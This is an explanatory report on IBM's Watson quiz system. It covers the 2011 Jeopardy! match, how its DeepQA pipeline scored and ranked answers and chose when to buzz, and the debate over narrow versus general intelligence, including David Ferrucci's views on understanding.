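# Question-answering machines and general intelligence: IBM's Watson and the argument over the gap

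## What do narrow and general intelligence mean for a machine that answers questions?

Watson was a computer system that IBM built to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz show. In a match broadcast in February 2011, it beat two of the most successful players in the show's history. Computer scientists call its task question answering (QA), which means returning a precise answer to a question in ordinary language, rather than a list of documents as a search engine would. QA systems date back to the 1960s, and each early one covered a single subject, such as baseball results or the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. Watson was an open-domain system, which had to handle questions about nearly anything.

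*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's description of the system, classes most Jeopardy! clues as factoid questions, whose answers are facts about one or more particular things, such as a person, a place or a date. One example comes from the category General Science: "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this form." The answer is light (or photons). Anyone with a physics textbook can check it, and the clue requires no opinion, plan or explanation.

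### The quiz and the match

Like all Jeopardy! clues, the phosphor clue is a statement with a gap in it, and the player has to reply in the form of a question, "What is light?" That format is trivial for a computer, and the rules about who may answer and how answers are scored matter more. Three players face a board of thirty clues, each with a dollar value. The host reads a clue aloud, and when he finishes, a light shows that the players may press their buzzers. Anyone who presses too early loses half a second. The first player to buzz in gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's total, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try.

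A player who guesses at everything will lose money, so a good player must judge which answers to trust. Watson did this by computing a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its answer was right, before it was time to buzz. Players also bet on three hidden "Daily Doubles" in each game and on the last clue, Final Jeopardy, for which everyone wagers in secret.

IBM and the show's producers made some allowances for the machine by leaving out clues that depend on a picture, sound or video, and clues that the host has to explain aloud before anyone can attempt them. For Jennings and Rutter, the signal to buzz was a light, which takes a person tenths of a second to see. Watson received an electronic signal instead and pressed its button with a mechanical finger.

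IBM had staged a contest of this kind before. In May 1997, its chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament controls. Ferrucci (2010), in slides also titled *Building Watson*, listed "The Next Deep Blue" among the new project's aims.

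Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, with Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, in the audience. Jennings had won 74 games and $2,522,700 in 2004, according to the game-show historian Adam Nedeff, and Rutter was an undefeated champion of 2000. The combined scores from two games decided the match. The broadcasts followed a month later, and PBS NewsHour's *Watson Wins* (2011) reported the last of them on 16 February. The Christian Science Monitor's *Watson on Jeopardy* printed the second game's scores and the combined totals, so the first game's scores can be found by subtraction.

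| | Watson | Ken Jennings | Brad Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Second game | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Both games | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

IBM's own history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, gives the same totals but wrongly has Watson and Rutter tied at the start of the second game. They were tied at $5,000 each halfway through the first game. Watson won the $1 million first prize, which IBM gave to charity.

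Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that a handful of games is not a statistically meaningful measure of how well a system answers questions, since a lucky Daily Double or a bold bet can decide the result. Practice games give a steadier measure. Watson won about 65 percent of roughly a hundred games against human players, some of them former contestants, so it was a very strong player but people could still beat it.

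The public reaction went much further. Jennings jokingly wrote "I for one welcome our new computer overlords" under his last answer, and The Christian Science Monitor asked in its headline whether HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was next. Whether a quiz score implies anything about a machine like HAL depends on how one defines general intelligence.

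### Narrow AI and general intelligence

A narrow AI performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) give the examples of a system that can write a new bedtime story every day and one that can beat any human at the board game Go. Neither could do the other's task, and they call such systems "practically useless" outside their specialties.

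Watson is slightly hard to classify because its one task covered so many subjects. Ferrucci and colleagues took a random sample of 20,000 clues and noted the word in each that indicates the type of answer ("country", "film", "maneuver"). They found 2,500 different words, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample. No chess program has to handle such variety. But narrowness depends on the range of tasks, and Watson did the same task whether the clue concerned ballet or chess openings. It produced a short answer and a confidence score.

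General intelligence is harder to define. In a machine it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means the ability to perform, and to learn to perform, about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person can. This is close to a definition by the roboticist Murray Shanahan, one of nine that *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compares. Two others on the list use different criteria. The definition in OpenAI's charter is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which ties AGI to the labour market and leaves out any skill that nobody pays for. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGIs, because generality is the key property and the models had enough of it.

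Definitions also differ in how much ability they require. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions, one of which requires a machine to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI if they use different definitions, such as the charter's and Shanahan's.

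### Where Watson stands on a scale of levels

Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing, for instance, only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The other axis is generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most mental tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. The entries below are theirs, as of September 2023.

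| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowds of human workers hired online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and other language models |
| 2, Competent | at least the median of skilled adults | Watson; Siri; Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none yet |
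| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet |

Morris and colleagues class Watson as Competent Narrow AI, which looks low for a machine that had beaten Jennings and Rutter. IBM rates it much higher in an explanation of AGI, listing the Jeopardy! victory (which it misdates to 2013) with AlphaFold as arguably a narrow version of superhuman intelligence. Neither label fits the quiz machine well, and Expert or Virtuoso would be closer. Watson lost about a third of its practice games, so it did not outperform every human, but it won the rest against very strong players, which put it well above the median. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and give no reason for this one. They list Watson with Siri and Alexa, so they may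 have been thinking of the products that IBM later sold under the Watson name.

Cuéllar and colleagues recommend the scheme but rate AlphaGo as superhuman, one level above its place in the original grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival ways to define AGI, finds that the link between human percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. Morris and colleagues themselves leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a general system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

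For a machine like Watson, breadth is the cruder dimension of the grid by Morris and colleagues, because it has only two categories, narrow and general. An open-domain quiz player and a chess computer both count as narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in steps instead. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as binary. On a graded scale, Watson might well sit a step above Deep Blue. It would still be near the bottom, because such a scale counts the tasks a system has mastered, and answering questions about ballet as well as physics is still one task.

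### Four things that people mean by "the gap"

People who say that Watson was far from human intelligence may mean that it could do only a narrow range of tasks, that it had limited ability to learn new ones, that it had a limited grasp of meaning, or that it lacked goals or awareness of its own. These four categories are this report's own, and later sections use them.

Range is the easiest to observe. Watson could only play a quiz game, while a person who is good at quizzes can also cook, console a friend and read a map. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a sequel to the levels paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human cognition into ten faculties and propose to test machines on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Compared with that sample, Watson would have done very well on memory for facts. It would also have shown some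 ability in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, because buzzing well depends on judging one's own answers. But a quiz without pictures or sound doesn't test perception, and it tests very little social cognition. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage.

A machine could do many things and still be unable to learn a new one. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite of generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. The usual evidence is transfer, the use of what was built or learned for one task on a different task. With Watson, the people working on it did much of the learning. Given a clue about something whose end deserved an exclamation point in 1918, an early version answered "a sentence" instead of World War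 I. Ferrucci's team studied the mistake and improved the way the system weighed dates. Statistical training did adjust how much each algorithm counted, but those adjustments were made for Jeopardy!

Objections about meaning are different because a machine's score, however high, need not answer them. The philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and he rejected that view. Someone who agrees with him can accept every dollar figure in the table of results and still deny that Watson knew what a phosphor is. Morris and colleagues leave understanding out of their definition because they want to rate what a system can do, regardless of what happens inside it, and they see no scientific consensus on how to test a machine for such attributes. This makes their levels easier to apply but doesn't address the objections of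 people for whom understanding was the main issue.

Goals and awareness have been part of the idea of AGI from early on. In the first book to use the term as its title, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin require an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve and learn to solve varied problems. The levels paper drops consciousness from the requirements and treats autonomy as a separate scale, which describes how much people leave to the machine. Having a goal is different from being aware: a chess program pursues checkmate, but hardly anyone thinks it is aware. A test of ability can miss both. Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from its propensities, or what it will tend to do. They say that propensities such as willingness to take risks and alignment with human values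 need their own tests.

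## How did Watson find the answer to a quiz clue?

Watson ran on software that IBM called DeepQA, an architecture, or plan for how many separate programs work together. The version that played Jeopardy! used more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for them. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, no single algorithm dominated, and how DeepQA combined the techniques mattered far more than any one of them.

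Their tests of two simpler methods help explain why they wanted a combination. One program used the words of a clue as a search query and gave the titles of the documents it found as answers. The other looked up the names in a clue in a database and returned related names. The search program got more clues right when it had to answer all of them, but its confidence scores were a poor guide to which answers were right. The database program's scores were more informative when it found a good match, but it could handle far fewer clues. Watson needed both wide coverage and reliable confidence scores to win at Jeopardy!

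### From the clue to a list of candidates

Watson had no access to the web during a game, so the team loaded it with text beforehand. They started with encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works. A program then used documents from this collection as seeds. For each seed, it retrieved related web pages, extracted passages that made sense on their own, and kept the ones most informative about the seed. The team also added existing databases, such as WordNet, which records relations between the meanings of English words.

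Watson analysed each clue's grammar and tried to identify its focus and the word that indicates the answer type. The focus is the part of the clue that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. For example, a chess clue about a move from the 1500s includes the words "this maneuver involves two pieces of the same color". Its focus is "this maneuver" and its answer type is "maneuver". Replacing the focus with "castling" gives a statement that Watson could compare with its texts. About 12 percent of clues have no explicit answer type. They refer to the answer only as "it" or "this", or not at all, so Watson had to infer the type from the context.

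Once the host revealed the answers to a few clues in a category, Watson also used them as evidence of what kind of answer the remaining clues needed. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) that this improved its accuracy by about 4 percent between the first clue in a category and the last. Some strong human players responded by choosing the high-value clues at the bottom of a column first, before Watson had learned much about the category, and there was some evidence that Jennings and Rutter did this too.

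Some clues express a relation that a database might contain. One asks for "the two states you could be reentering if you're crossing Florida's northern border". Watson could turn this into the query borders(Florida, ?x, north), in which ?x stands for the unknown answer, and a database of geography would return Georgia and Alabama. But Watson could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2 percent of clues, because the relations in Jeopardy! clues are too varied, and their wording varies even more. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that even a program good at detecting the most common relations would help with at most about a quarter of the questions.

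Other clues are easier to answer in parts. One gives two meanings of the same word, an annoying child and a rogue, which are unlikely to appear together in one sentence of an encyclopedia. DeepQA could run the whole process on each part and look for an answer common to both, in this case "rapscallion". It could also answer one part first and use the result in a new question. For a clue about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States then had no diplomatic relations, it would first find the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then ask which of them lies farthest north. Watson could try both the split and original versions of a clue and compare the support for their answers, so it did not have to establish beforehand that the clue needed splitting.

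Watson next searched its stored text for anything that might contain the answer. It sent several queries to more than one search engine and extracted short pieces from the results. It would take the title of an encyclopedia article about castling, for instance, or the names in a newspaper passage, as candidate answers. For a few answer types, such as "U.S. President", it could take every item on a stored list. The search produced several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong.

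The team accepted all these wrong candidates because no later step could restore an answer that the search had missed. They tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. Watson had practically no chance of answering the rest correctly.

Analyzing every candidate in detail would have taken too long, so Watson first ran quick checks, such as whether a candidate was likely to be the right type of answer. Ferrucci and colleagues call this soft filtering. Only the candidates that passed, about 100 of them, went on to the slower analysis. The others stayed in the final ranking, but without the additional evidence from that analysis.

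### Why word matching cannot tell Ford from Nixon

For each candidate that passed the filter, Watson searched its texts again for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue. It then ran more than 50 scoring programs, or scorers, on those passages. Each scorer computed a number for how well one kind of evidence supported the candidate.

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The right answer is Nixon, and one passage Watson retrieved reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." The passage contains both names, so it could be evidence for either man.

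One scorer counts the words that the clue and the passage have in common and gives more weight to rare words. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, explain that a word found in many documents is weak evidence that any one of them is relevant, while a rare word is much stronger evidence. "Pardoned" and the date therefore count for more than "on". But the passage shares these words with the clue whether the candidate is Ford or Nixon, so both get nearly the same score.

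Another scorer looks for long stretches of similar text, using a method that biologists developed to compare molecules. It can match "on Sept. 8, 1974" with the date in the clue, but this again supports both men equally. The false sentence "Nixon pardoned Ford on Sept. 8, 1974" contains the same words as the true one and ends with the same stretch of text, so a scorer that only counts words could not tell them apart.

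The difference lies in who did what to whom. Another scorer captures this by comparing logical forms. A logical form is a graph in which the points are words and the lines joining them are relationships, such as subject and object. In the passage, Ford is the subject of "pardoned" and Nixon is its object. In the clue, "he" received the pardon, so it is also the object, even though it comes first in the sentence. Nixon therefore matches "he" and gets a good score, while Ford, as the subject, gets a lower one.

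Word matching can favour a wrong answer. Welty's *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson* gives the example of a clue about an explorer, which says that in May 1898 Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of his arrival in India. A sentence about a man called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal, shares most of the clue's important words. The sentence with the right answer, which describes Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498, shares hardly any. To connect it to the clue, a system must subtract 400 from 1898, match "landed in" with "arrival in", and find that Kappad Beach is in India. Watson had separate components for dates, paraphrases and geography, so it could collect all three kinds of evidence for the same candidate.

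Checking an answer's type could also take several steps. Slides by Ferrucci and colleagues use a biology clue that asks for the "liquid cushioning the nucleus" of a cell, which is cytoplasm. The type scorer first gives cytoplasm only 0.2 as a liquid and gives plasma, a wrong answer, 0.7. Watson then finds a text that describes cytoplasm as a fluid. Because it had learned from large amounts of text that "fluid" and "liquid" are connected, it could use this description to raise cytoplasm's score.

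IBM added the score for dates later. According to Welty, an early version of Watson without it answered "President Bush" to a clue about the first foreigner to address a joint session of Congress, in 1824. With the date score, Lafayette ranked higher.

### From many scores to one confidence

Before ranking the candidates, Watson had to combine the evidence for each. A candidate might appear in several passages and so have several values for the same score. In *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, Gondek, Lally and colleagues describe one way of adding these values, which they call a decaying sum. The best passage counts in full, the next best counts for half, the one after that for a quarter, and so on. A few passages that match the clue well then outweigh many that match it poorly.

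Different names for the same answer posed a similar problem. A database might support "John F. Kennedy" while most news articles use "JFK", and unless Watson merged the two, it would treat them as competing answers. But if it wrongly merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and answered with the airport, it would lose a clue it had nearly won. To avoid this, Watson usually kept whichever version had ranked higher before the merger. In one practice game, it merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword". When the host asked it to be more specific, it correctly answered "Excalibur".

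The remaining task was to turn hundreds of scores into a single confidence. Watson did this with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed number called the offset, and converts the total, E, into a value between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A total of zero gives a confidence of one half, a large positive total gives a value close to 1, and a large negative total gives a value close to 0.

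A simplified version of the pardon clue, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose there are only three scores, each between 0 and 1. Shared words and matching sequences each have a weight of 1, logical form has a weight of 4, and the offset is −4.

| Candidate | Shared words | Matching sequence | Logical form | Total E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
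| Ford | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.7 | 0.15 |

Nixon's total is −4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + (4 × 0.9) = 1.1. Both men have the same scores for shared words and matching sequences, so only the logical form score separates them. The confidences do not add up to 1 because the formula treats whether each candidate is right as a separate yes-or-no question.

Gondek and colleagues set Watson's weights by training it on about 25,000 old Jeopardy! clues with known answers. These clues produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 numerical features. Most of the features were scores for evidence, and others described the clue. The training procedure was designed to find the weights that best separated the right pairs from the wrong ones. Each clue had about 228 candidates on average, so only a tiny minority of the pairs were right. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and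 several other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better.

Watson applied this kind of model several times in a row. An early round kept the best 100 candidates and a later one kept five, because evidence that makes little difference among a hundred candidates can be decisive among a few good ones. It also used separate models for different classes of question, since evidence that helps answer a factoid question may be of little use for a puzzle.

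In a weighted sum, one extreme value can outweigh all the others. For a clue about the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology, an early version of Watson ranked the film title *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman* above Pasteur. Welty traces the mistake to a single score of 16.2, when the others were mostly between 0 and 1. The team solved this by capping every score at the highest value from training.

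### When to press the button

Once Watson had a best answer and a confidence, it still had to decide whether to buzz. The simplest rule ignores the other players. If the clue is worth D dollars and the confidence is c, a right answer gains D with probability c, and a wrong one loses D with probability 1 − c. The average gain from answering is therefore

cD − (1 − c)D = (2c − 1)D

Staying silent gains nothing, so answering is better whenever (2c − 1)D is greater than zero, which is when c is greater than one half. The clue's value doesn't affect this rule, because a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses. On an $800 clue, answering "Nixon" at the invented confidence of 0.75 would gain $400 on average, while answering "Ford" at about 0.15 would lose $560.

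The rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. If a system is right only 40 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.6, it will buzz on those clues and lose money.

In most situations, Watson used a confidence threshold close to 50 percent. Many of the former contestants who played practice games against it were surprised that the figure was so low, and some objected strongly. But Tesauro and colleagues argue that the best threshold is often even lower, because staying silent gives opponents a better chance to score. A player who is 50 percent confident gains nothing on average by either answering or staying silent, so the effect on opponents favors answering.

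Their argument replaces dollars with the chance of winning the whole game. Let G be the amount by which a right answer raises this chance, and let N be the change if the player stays silent. N is negative, because an opponent may then answer and score. A wrong answer costs the player G and also lets the others try, which costs roughly another N. Answering is therefore at least as good as silence when

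cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N

Rearranging gives c ≥ G / (2G − N), which is always below one half when N is negative. In simulated games between average human contestants, a right answer to a $1,000 clue early in the game raised the chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points, and staying silent lowered it by about 0.96 points. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 0.436. Accounting for contestants' tendency to know the same things raises the threshold to 0.442. For $200 clues, the simulations give a threshold of about 0.42, because opponents are more likely to know the answer to an easy clue.

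Watson kept its threshold of 50 percent anyway, and Tesauro and colleagues think this may have been prudent. When Watson's confidence was near 50 percent, it was right slightly less often than that. Its wrong answers in this range also often revealed the right one to the other players.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold could change drastically. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. Players can at most double their scores in Final Jeopardy, so Watson would be certain to win if it entered that round with more than twice as much as either opponent. A right answer would guarantee this, while a wrong one would leave it with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500. Whether Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent, the second-place player could stay in contention only by answering the clue correctly.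 Watson had nothing to lose by answering, so the correct threshold was zero.

### Precision and the share of questions answered

Watson could choose not to answer, so the percentage of all clues it would get right doesn't fully describe its ability. Ferrucci and colleagues used both the share of questions the system chooses to answer and its precision, which is the share of those answers that are right. They use the word "accuracy" only for precision when the system has to answer every question. Raising the confidence threshold makes a system answer fewer questions, and its precision goes up if its confidence estimates are reliable.

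They explain the effect of good confidence with two imaginary systems, each of which has the right answer to 40 out of 100 questions. The first has perfect confidence, so it ranks all 40 right answers above all its wrong ones. If it answers only the 50 questions it is most confident about, it gets 40 right, a precision of 80 percent. The second system's confidence is meaningless, so using it to choose 50 questions is no better than choosing at random. It gets about 20 right, and its precision stays at about 40 percent however many questions it answers.

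A new component could therefore help Watson even if it rarely changed the top answer. Murdock and Tesauro compared versions of Watson with and without a group of components that checked answer types. The components raised precision more when the system answered 70 percent of the questions than when it answered all of them. This suggests that they improved Watson's confidence estimates as well as its answers.

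The team based its target on human performance. In nearly 2,000 past games, the winner typically answered between 40 and 50 percent of the questions, with 85 to 95 percent precision. During his long winning streak, Jennings answered an average of 62 percent of the questions with 92 percent precision. These figures are not directly comparable with Watson's test results, because a human winner had to beat two other people to the buzzer, while Watson in the tests could answer any question it chose.

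Existing systems fell far short of this standard. Four people had worked for six years on PIQUANT, IBM's previous QA system, which ranked among the top three to five in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a regular evaluation of such systems. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered 13 percent of a sample of 500 Jeopardy! clues correctly. Even on the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest, its precision was only 47 percent. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, also scored below 15 percent. The Watson team deliberately spent little time adapting either system and acknowledges that more work would have improved both. But the team also spent many months trying to build on the standard approach and published algorithms, without much success, and adopted DeepQA instead in late 2007.

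By the end of 2008, about 70 percent of DeepQA's answers were right when it answered 70 percent of the questions. It needed two hours to answer a single question on one processor. Since the scorers could work on different candidates at the same time, the team spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, about 85 percent of the answers were right with the same share of questions answered, or about 60 right answers for every 100 clues. A core team of about 20 people worked on the system for three years and ran more than 5,500 experiments to reach this point.

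Ferrucci and colleagues also report that progress had slowed in the months before they wrote. The remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialised that solving one would help with only a few clues. Puzzles were among the specialised problems. In the category Rhyme Time, for example, the answer is a rhyming phrase, such as "soccer locker" for the place where Pelé keeps his ball. Puzzles of all types make up only 2 to 3 percent of clues, but they usually fill a whole category. A player who misses all five clues in a category can lose the game, so the team had to write special methods for puzzles.

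### What kind of question the design assumes

The two types of clue that IBM and the show's producers left out of the contest would have been difficult in a different way. One clue shows a picture of a B-52 bomber and asks for its name. DeepQA works on text, but the important information here is in the picture. In another category, the host explains that each clue is a word made up of two postal abbreviations, and the players have to name the states, so the answer to "Vain" is Virginia and Indiana. A person can apply a rule like this after hearing it once, but Watson's puzzle methods were for types of puzzle that the team had prepared for. Ferrucci and colleagues considered both types interesting problems for AI, but outside the scope of the project.

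Even within text, the pipeline was designed for short answers. The search extracted names, titles and brief phrases, the scorers measured how well each one fit the clue, and the training data labeled each one as right or wrong. Watson could do a little assembly, as when it joined two film titles to answer a Before and After puzzle. But a question such as why Ford pardoned Nixon calls for an explanation that weighs several motives. DeepQA had no step for composing one, so it could only have looked for a phrase to serve as the answer.

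The architecture was still more flexible than a program for a single game, since its developers could replace its sources and scorers and retrain it on new questions. The team soon tried it on the TREC questions, which were simpler in form than Jeopardy! clues but also called for short factual answers.

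## What did Watson's builders say it lacked?

In 2010, before Watson played Jennings and Rutter, its builders Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that the Jeopardy challenge "does not address all aspects of QA" and would not settle question answering the way Deep Blue may have settled computer chess. Chess has complete rules, so once a program beats the world champion, there is little left to show about how well it plays. Question answering is more open-ended because people also ask for reasons, comparisons and advice.

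IBM's team also hoped to support people in health care, customer service and legal compliance. These people often have to justify an answer to someone else and may need to find every relevant document, while a quiz player needs only one right answer and never has to explain it. The limit the team described was therefore the narrow range of tasks that both Watson and the quiz covered.

Watson's builders were more optimistic about transfer to other tasks. They preferred not to collect facts by hand for Jeopardy! and tried to write general language-processing tools that could use existing texts and databases. If this succeeded, parts of Watson might be useful elsewhere.

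### Why the team did not aim for understanding

Ferrucci said his goal with Watson was "to simply solve a task". Keany, a former *Jeopardy!* champion, quotes him in the Discover magazine article *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy!*. Keany distinguishes people who want AI to solve problems from people who want it to think as creatively as humans do, and puts Ferrucci firmly in the first group.

That description fits the project better than it fits Ferrucci. According to *David Ferrucci on Creating IBM’s Watson* (Danaylov, 2012), he specialised for his doctorate in knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how to store knowledge so that a program can draw conclusions from it. In *David Ferrucci*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called language understanding a lasting passion and said that as a scientist he cared a lot about how people think. He kept both interests out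 of Watson because he had a deadline.

IBM executives began proposing a Jeopardy! machine in 2004, but for about two years senior researchers told them the idea was crazy. Ferrucci argued for it at the end of 2006, after some brief experiments, and promised a result in three to five years. He thought language understanding was too hard a problem to solve in that time, so he decided at the outset that Watson would not work by interpreting a question, connecting it to knowledge about its subject and reasoning over that knowledge. He also turned away researchers who wanted to join the project to study how humans answer questions.

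One colleague told Ferrucci that question answering would need its own version of Maxwell's equations, which unify electricity and magnetism. Ferrucci answered that the project would fail if it depended on a discovery like that. He assumed instead that existing techniques would be good enough if the team could combine them well, see where the combination broke, and fix it.

He enforced this with a strict rule. Even if a researcher improved a grammar parser by 2 percent on the usual measure, the new version got into Watson only if experiments showed that it helped the whole system answer questions. The rule therefore excluded any component that read the clues more deeply but didn't improve Watson's answers or confidence.

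Ferrucci says that Watson was not a success in natural language understanding, and adds that understanding was never the goal. He is reporting a design decision, so his statement carries more weight than a guess based on Watson's mistakes would, though philosophers can still dispute what counts as understanding.

*Weighing Watson's Impact*, a 2011 report in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large society for computer scientists, cites the technology consultant Richard Doherty, who called Watson the most significant breakthrough of the century. Ferrucci also used the word "breakthrough", but he meant the way his team had integrated language processing, information retrieval, knowledge representation, machine learning and reasoning. Developers could work on their algorithms independently, without having to agree with one another, because regular tests of the full system showed what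 each algorithm contributed.

Integration was also Ferrucci's speciality. Before Watson, he led the development of UIMA, the software framework Watson ran on, which lets separate programs for analysing text and speech work together. But his team's results support the claim better than his background does. Watson far outperformed IBM's earlier system on Jeopardy! clues, and Ferrucci says the team also did dramatically better on the older QA problems when it went back to them.

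Lillian Lee, a specialist in language processing at Cornell University, told the magazine something between the two views. She called Watson an extraordinary achievement and thought it deserved more credit for learning than Deep Blue. Some observers had dismissed the chess computer as brute force, she said, but Watson had to work out how to assess and combine very different kinds of evidence. She was praising Watson's ability to answer questions on a broad range of subjects in real time, which the match tested, but supporting Doherty's verdict would require evidence from other tasks.

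After the match, Ferrucci, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that his team had "only scratched the surface" of natural language understanding. The open problem was to connect language to some internal representation, so that a system could learn from text on its own and reason about what it learned. The team had stopped pursuing small improvements to its parsers and now wanted to build a loop in which the system would extract basic grammar and meaning, learn from context, and ask users for knowledge that is hard to find in text. Ferrucci thought the approach needed such a loop to extend beyond one domain, which implies that DeepQA could not yet extend itself by learning in this way.

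### Copying an answer and understanding it

Ferrucci left IBM in 2012 for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and later founded Elemental Cognition, which set out to build AI that understands the world the way people do. By 2019, he had a fuller account of what Watson lacked.

He illustrated it with his daughter's homework. In first grade, she had to read a text about electricity and say how it is created. The text mentioned water flowing over turbines, so she could answer correctly by copying those words. But she told him that she had no idea what they meant, or even what electricity was.

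In Ferrucci's terms, she had no framework for the sentence. A framework is a set of basic ideas that a reader brings to a text to interpret it. For example, people interpret a political event by assuming that the participants have goals, that resources are scarce, and that some participants have more power than others. Watson could work out from grammar that Ford gave the pardon and Nixon received it. A reader with a framework for politics can also ask what Ford hoped to achieve and what he might lose by it.

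Ferrucci allowed that grammar is a kind of framework, and Watson used it. But Watson lacked richer frameworks for what motivates people, what causes events, and where things are in time and space. It did have components for dates and geography, but they checked candidate answers one at a time and did not assemble the results into an account of Vasco da Gama's voyage.

Ferrucci thought the world contains effectively infinite particular situations but only a finite number of frameworks. He pictured the frameworks in layers, with a small set of primitive ideas at the bottom from which people build the rest. Someone who knows basketball but has never heard of soccer can treat the goal as a kind of hoop, look for other similarities and differences, and learn the new game quickly. On this view, Watson's lack of frameworks explains both its limited grasp of meaning and its limited ability to learn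 new tasks, since without them it had little to carry over from one subject to the next.

His idea of understanding is also social. He distinguished the ability to predict, which includes predicting the answer to a question, from the ability to explain a prediction in terms that people can follow and check. He did not deny that a machine with only the first ability is intelligent. It might even outperform people, but he called it an "alien intelligence" because nobody could discuss its reasons with it. The importance of the gap he described therefore depends partly on the machine's purpose, and is greatest for someone who wants to reason with a machine.

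Ferrucci also came to think that the human champions played the quiz more like Watson than he had expected. After hearing Jennings describe how he played, Ferrucci concluded that Jennings picked out a few cues in the clue, quickly searched his memory and made a shallow judgement of what fitted. Players have no time for anything deeper. If Ferrucci is right, a win at Jeopardy! shows little about how well a person or a machine understands, and the difference between them appears only when someone asks a follow-up question.

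Explanation matters so much to Ferrucci because of what happened when his father had a cardiac arrest. The ambulance took a long time to arrive, and doctors told Ferrucci that a patient with his father's four relevant features had a 98 percent chance of brain death. He asked for evidence that his father's own brain had stopped functioning, found their answer inadequate and refused to sign a do-not-resuscitate order. About a day later, his father was sitting up in bed with no brain damage.

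This is a weak argument against statistical reasoning. Even if an estimate of 98 percent is accurate, about two patients in every hundred will have the other outcome, so one recovery cannot show that the estimate was off. Ferrucci himself said that studies would be needed to find out how often examining the evidence directly does better. The story supports the narrower point that a person who must take responsibility for a decision may need reasons specific to the case.

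He didn't demand such reasons from every machine. If driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, he was not sure he would care that they couldn't explain their decisions. But he expected people to insist on explanations for decisions such as a longer prison sentence or a medical treatment that killed the patient.

### What Elemental Cognition tried to build

Elemental Cognition's design had two main parts. The first used neural networks and other machine learning to find patterns in data and make guesses from them. The second was meant to connect these guesses to frameworks, stored as graphs of logical relations, so that the system could reason in terms that people share.

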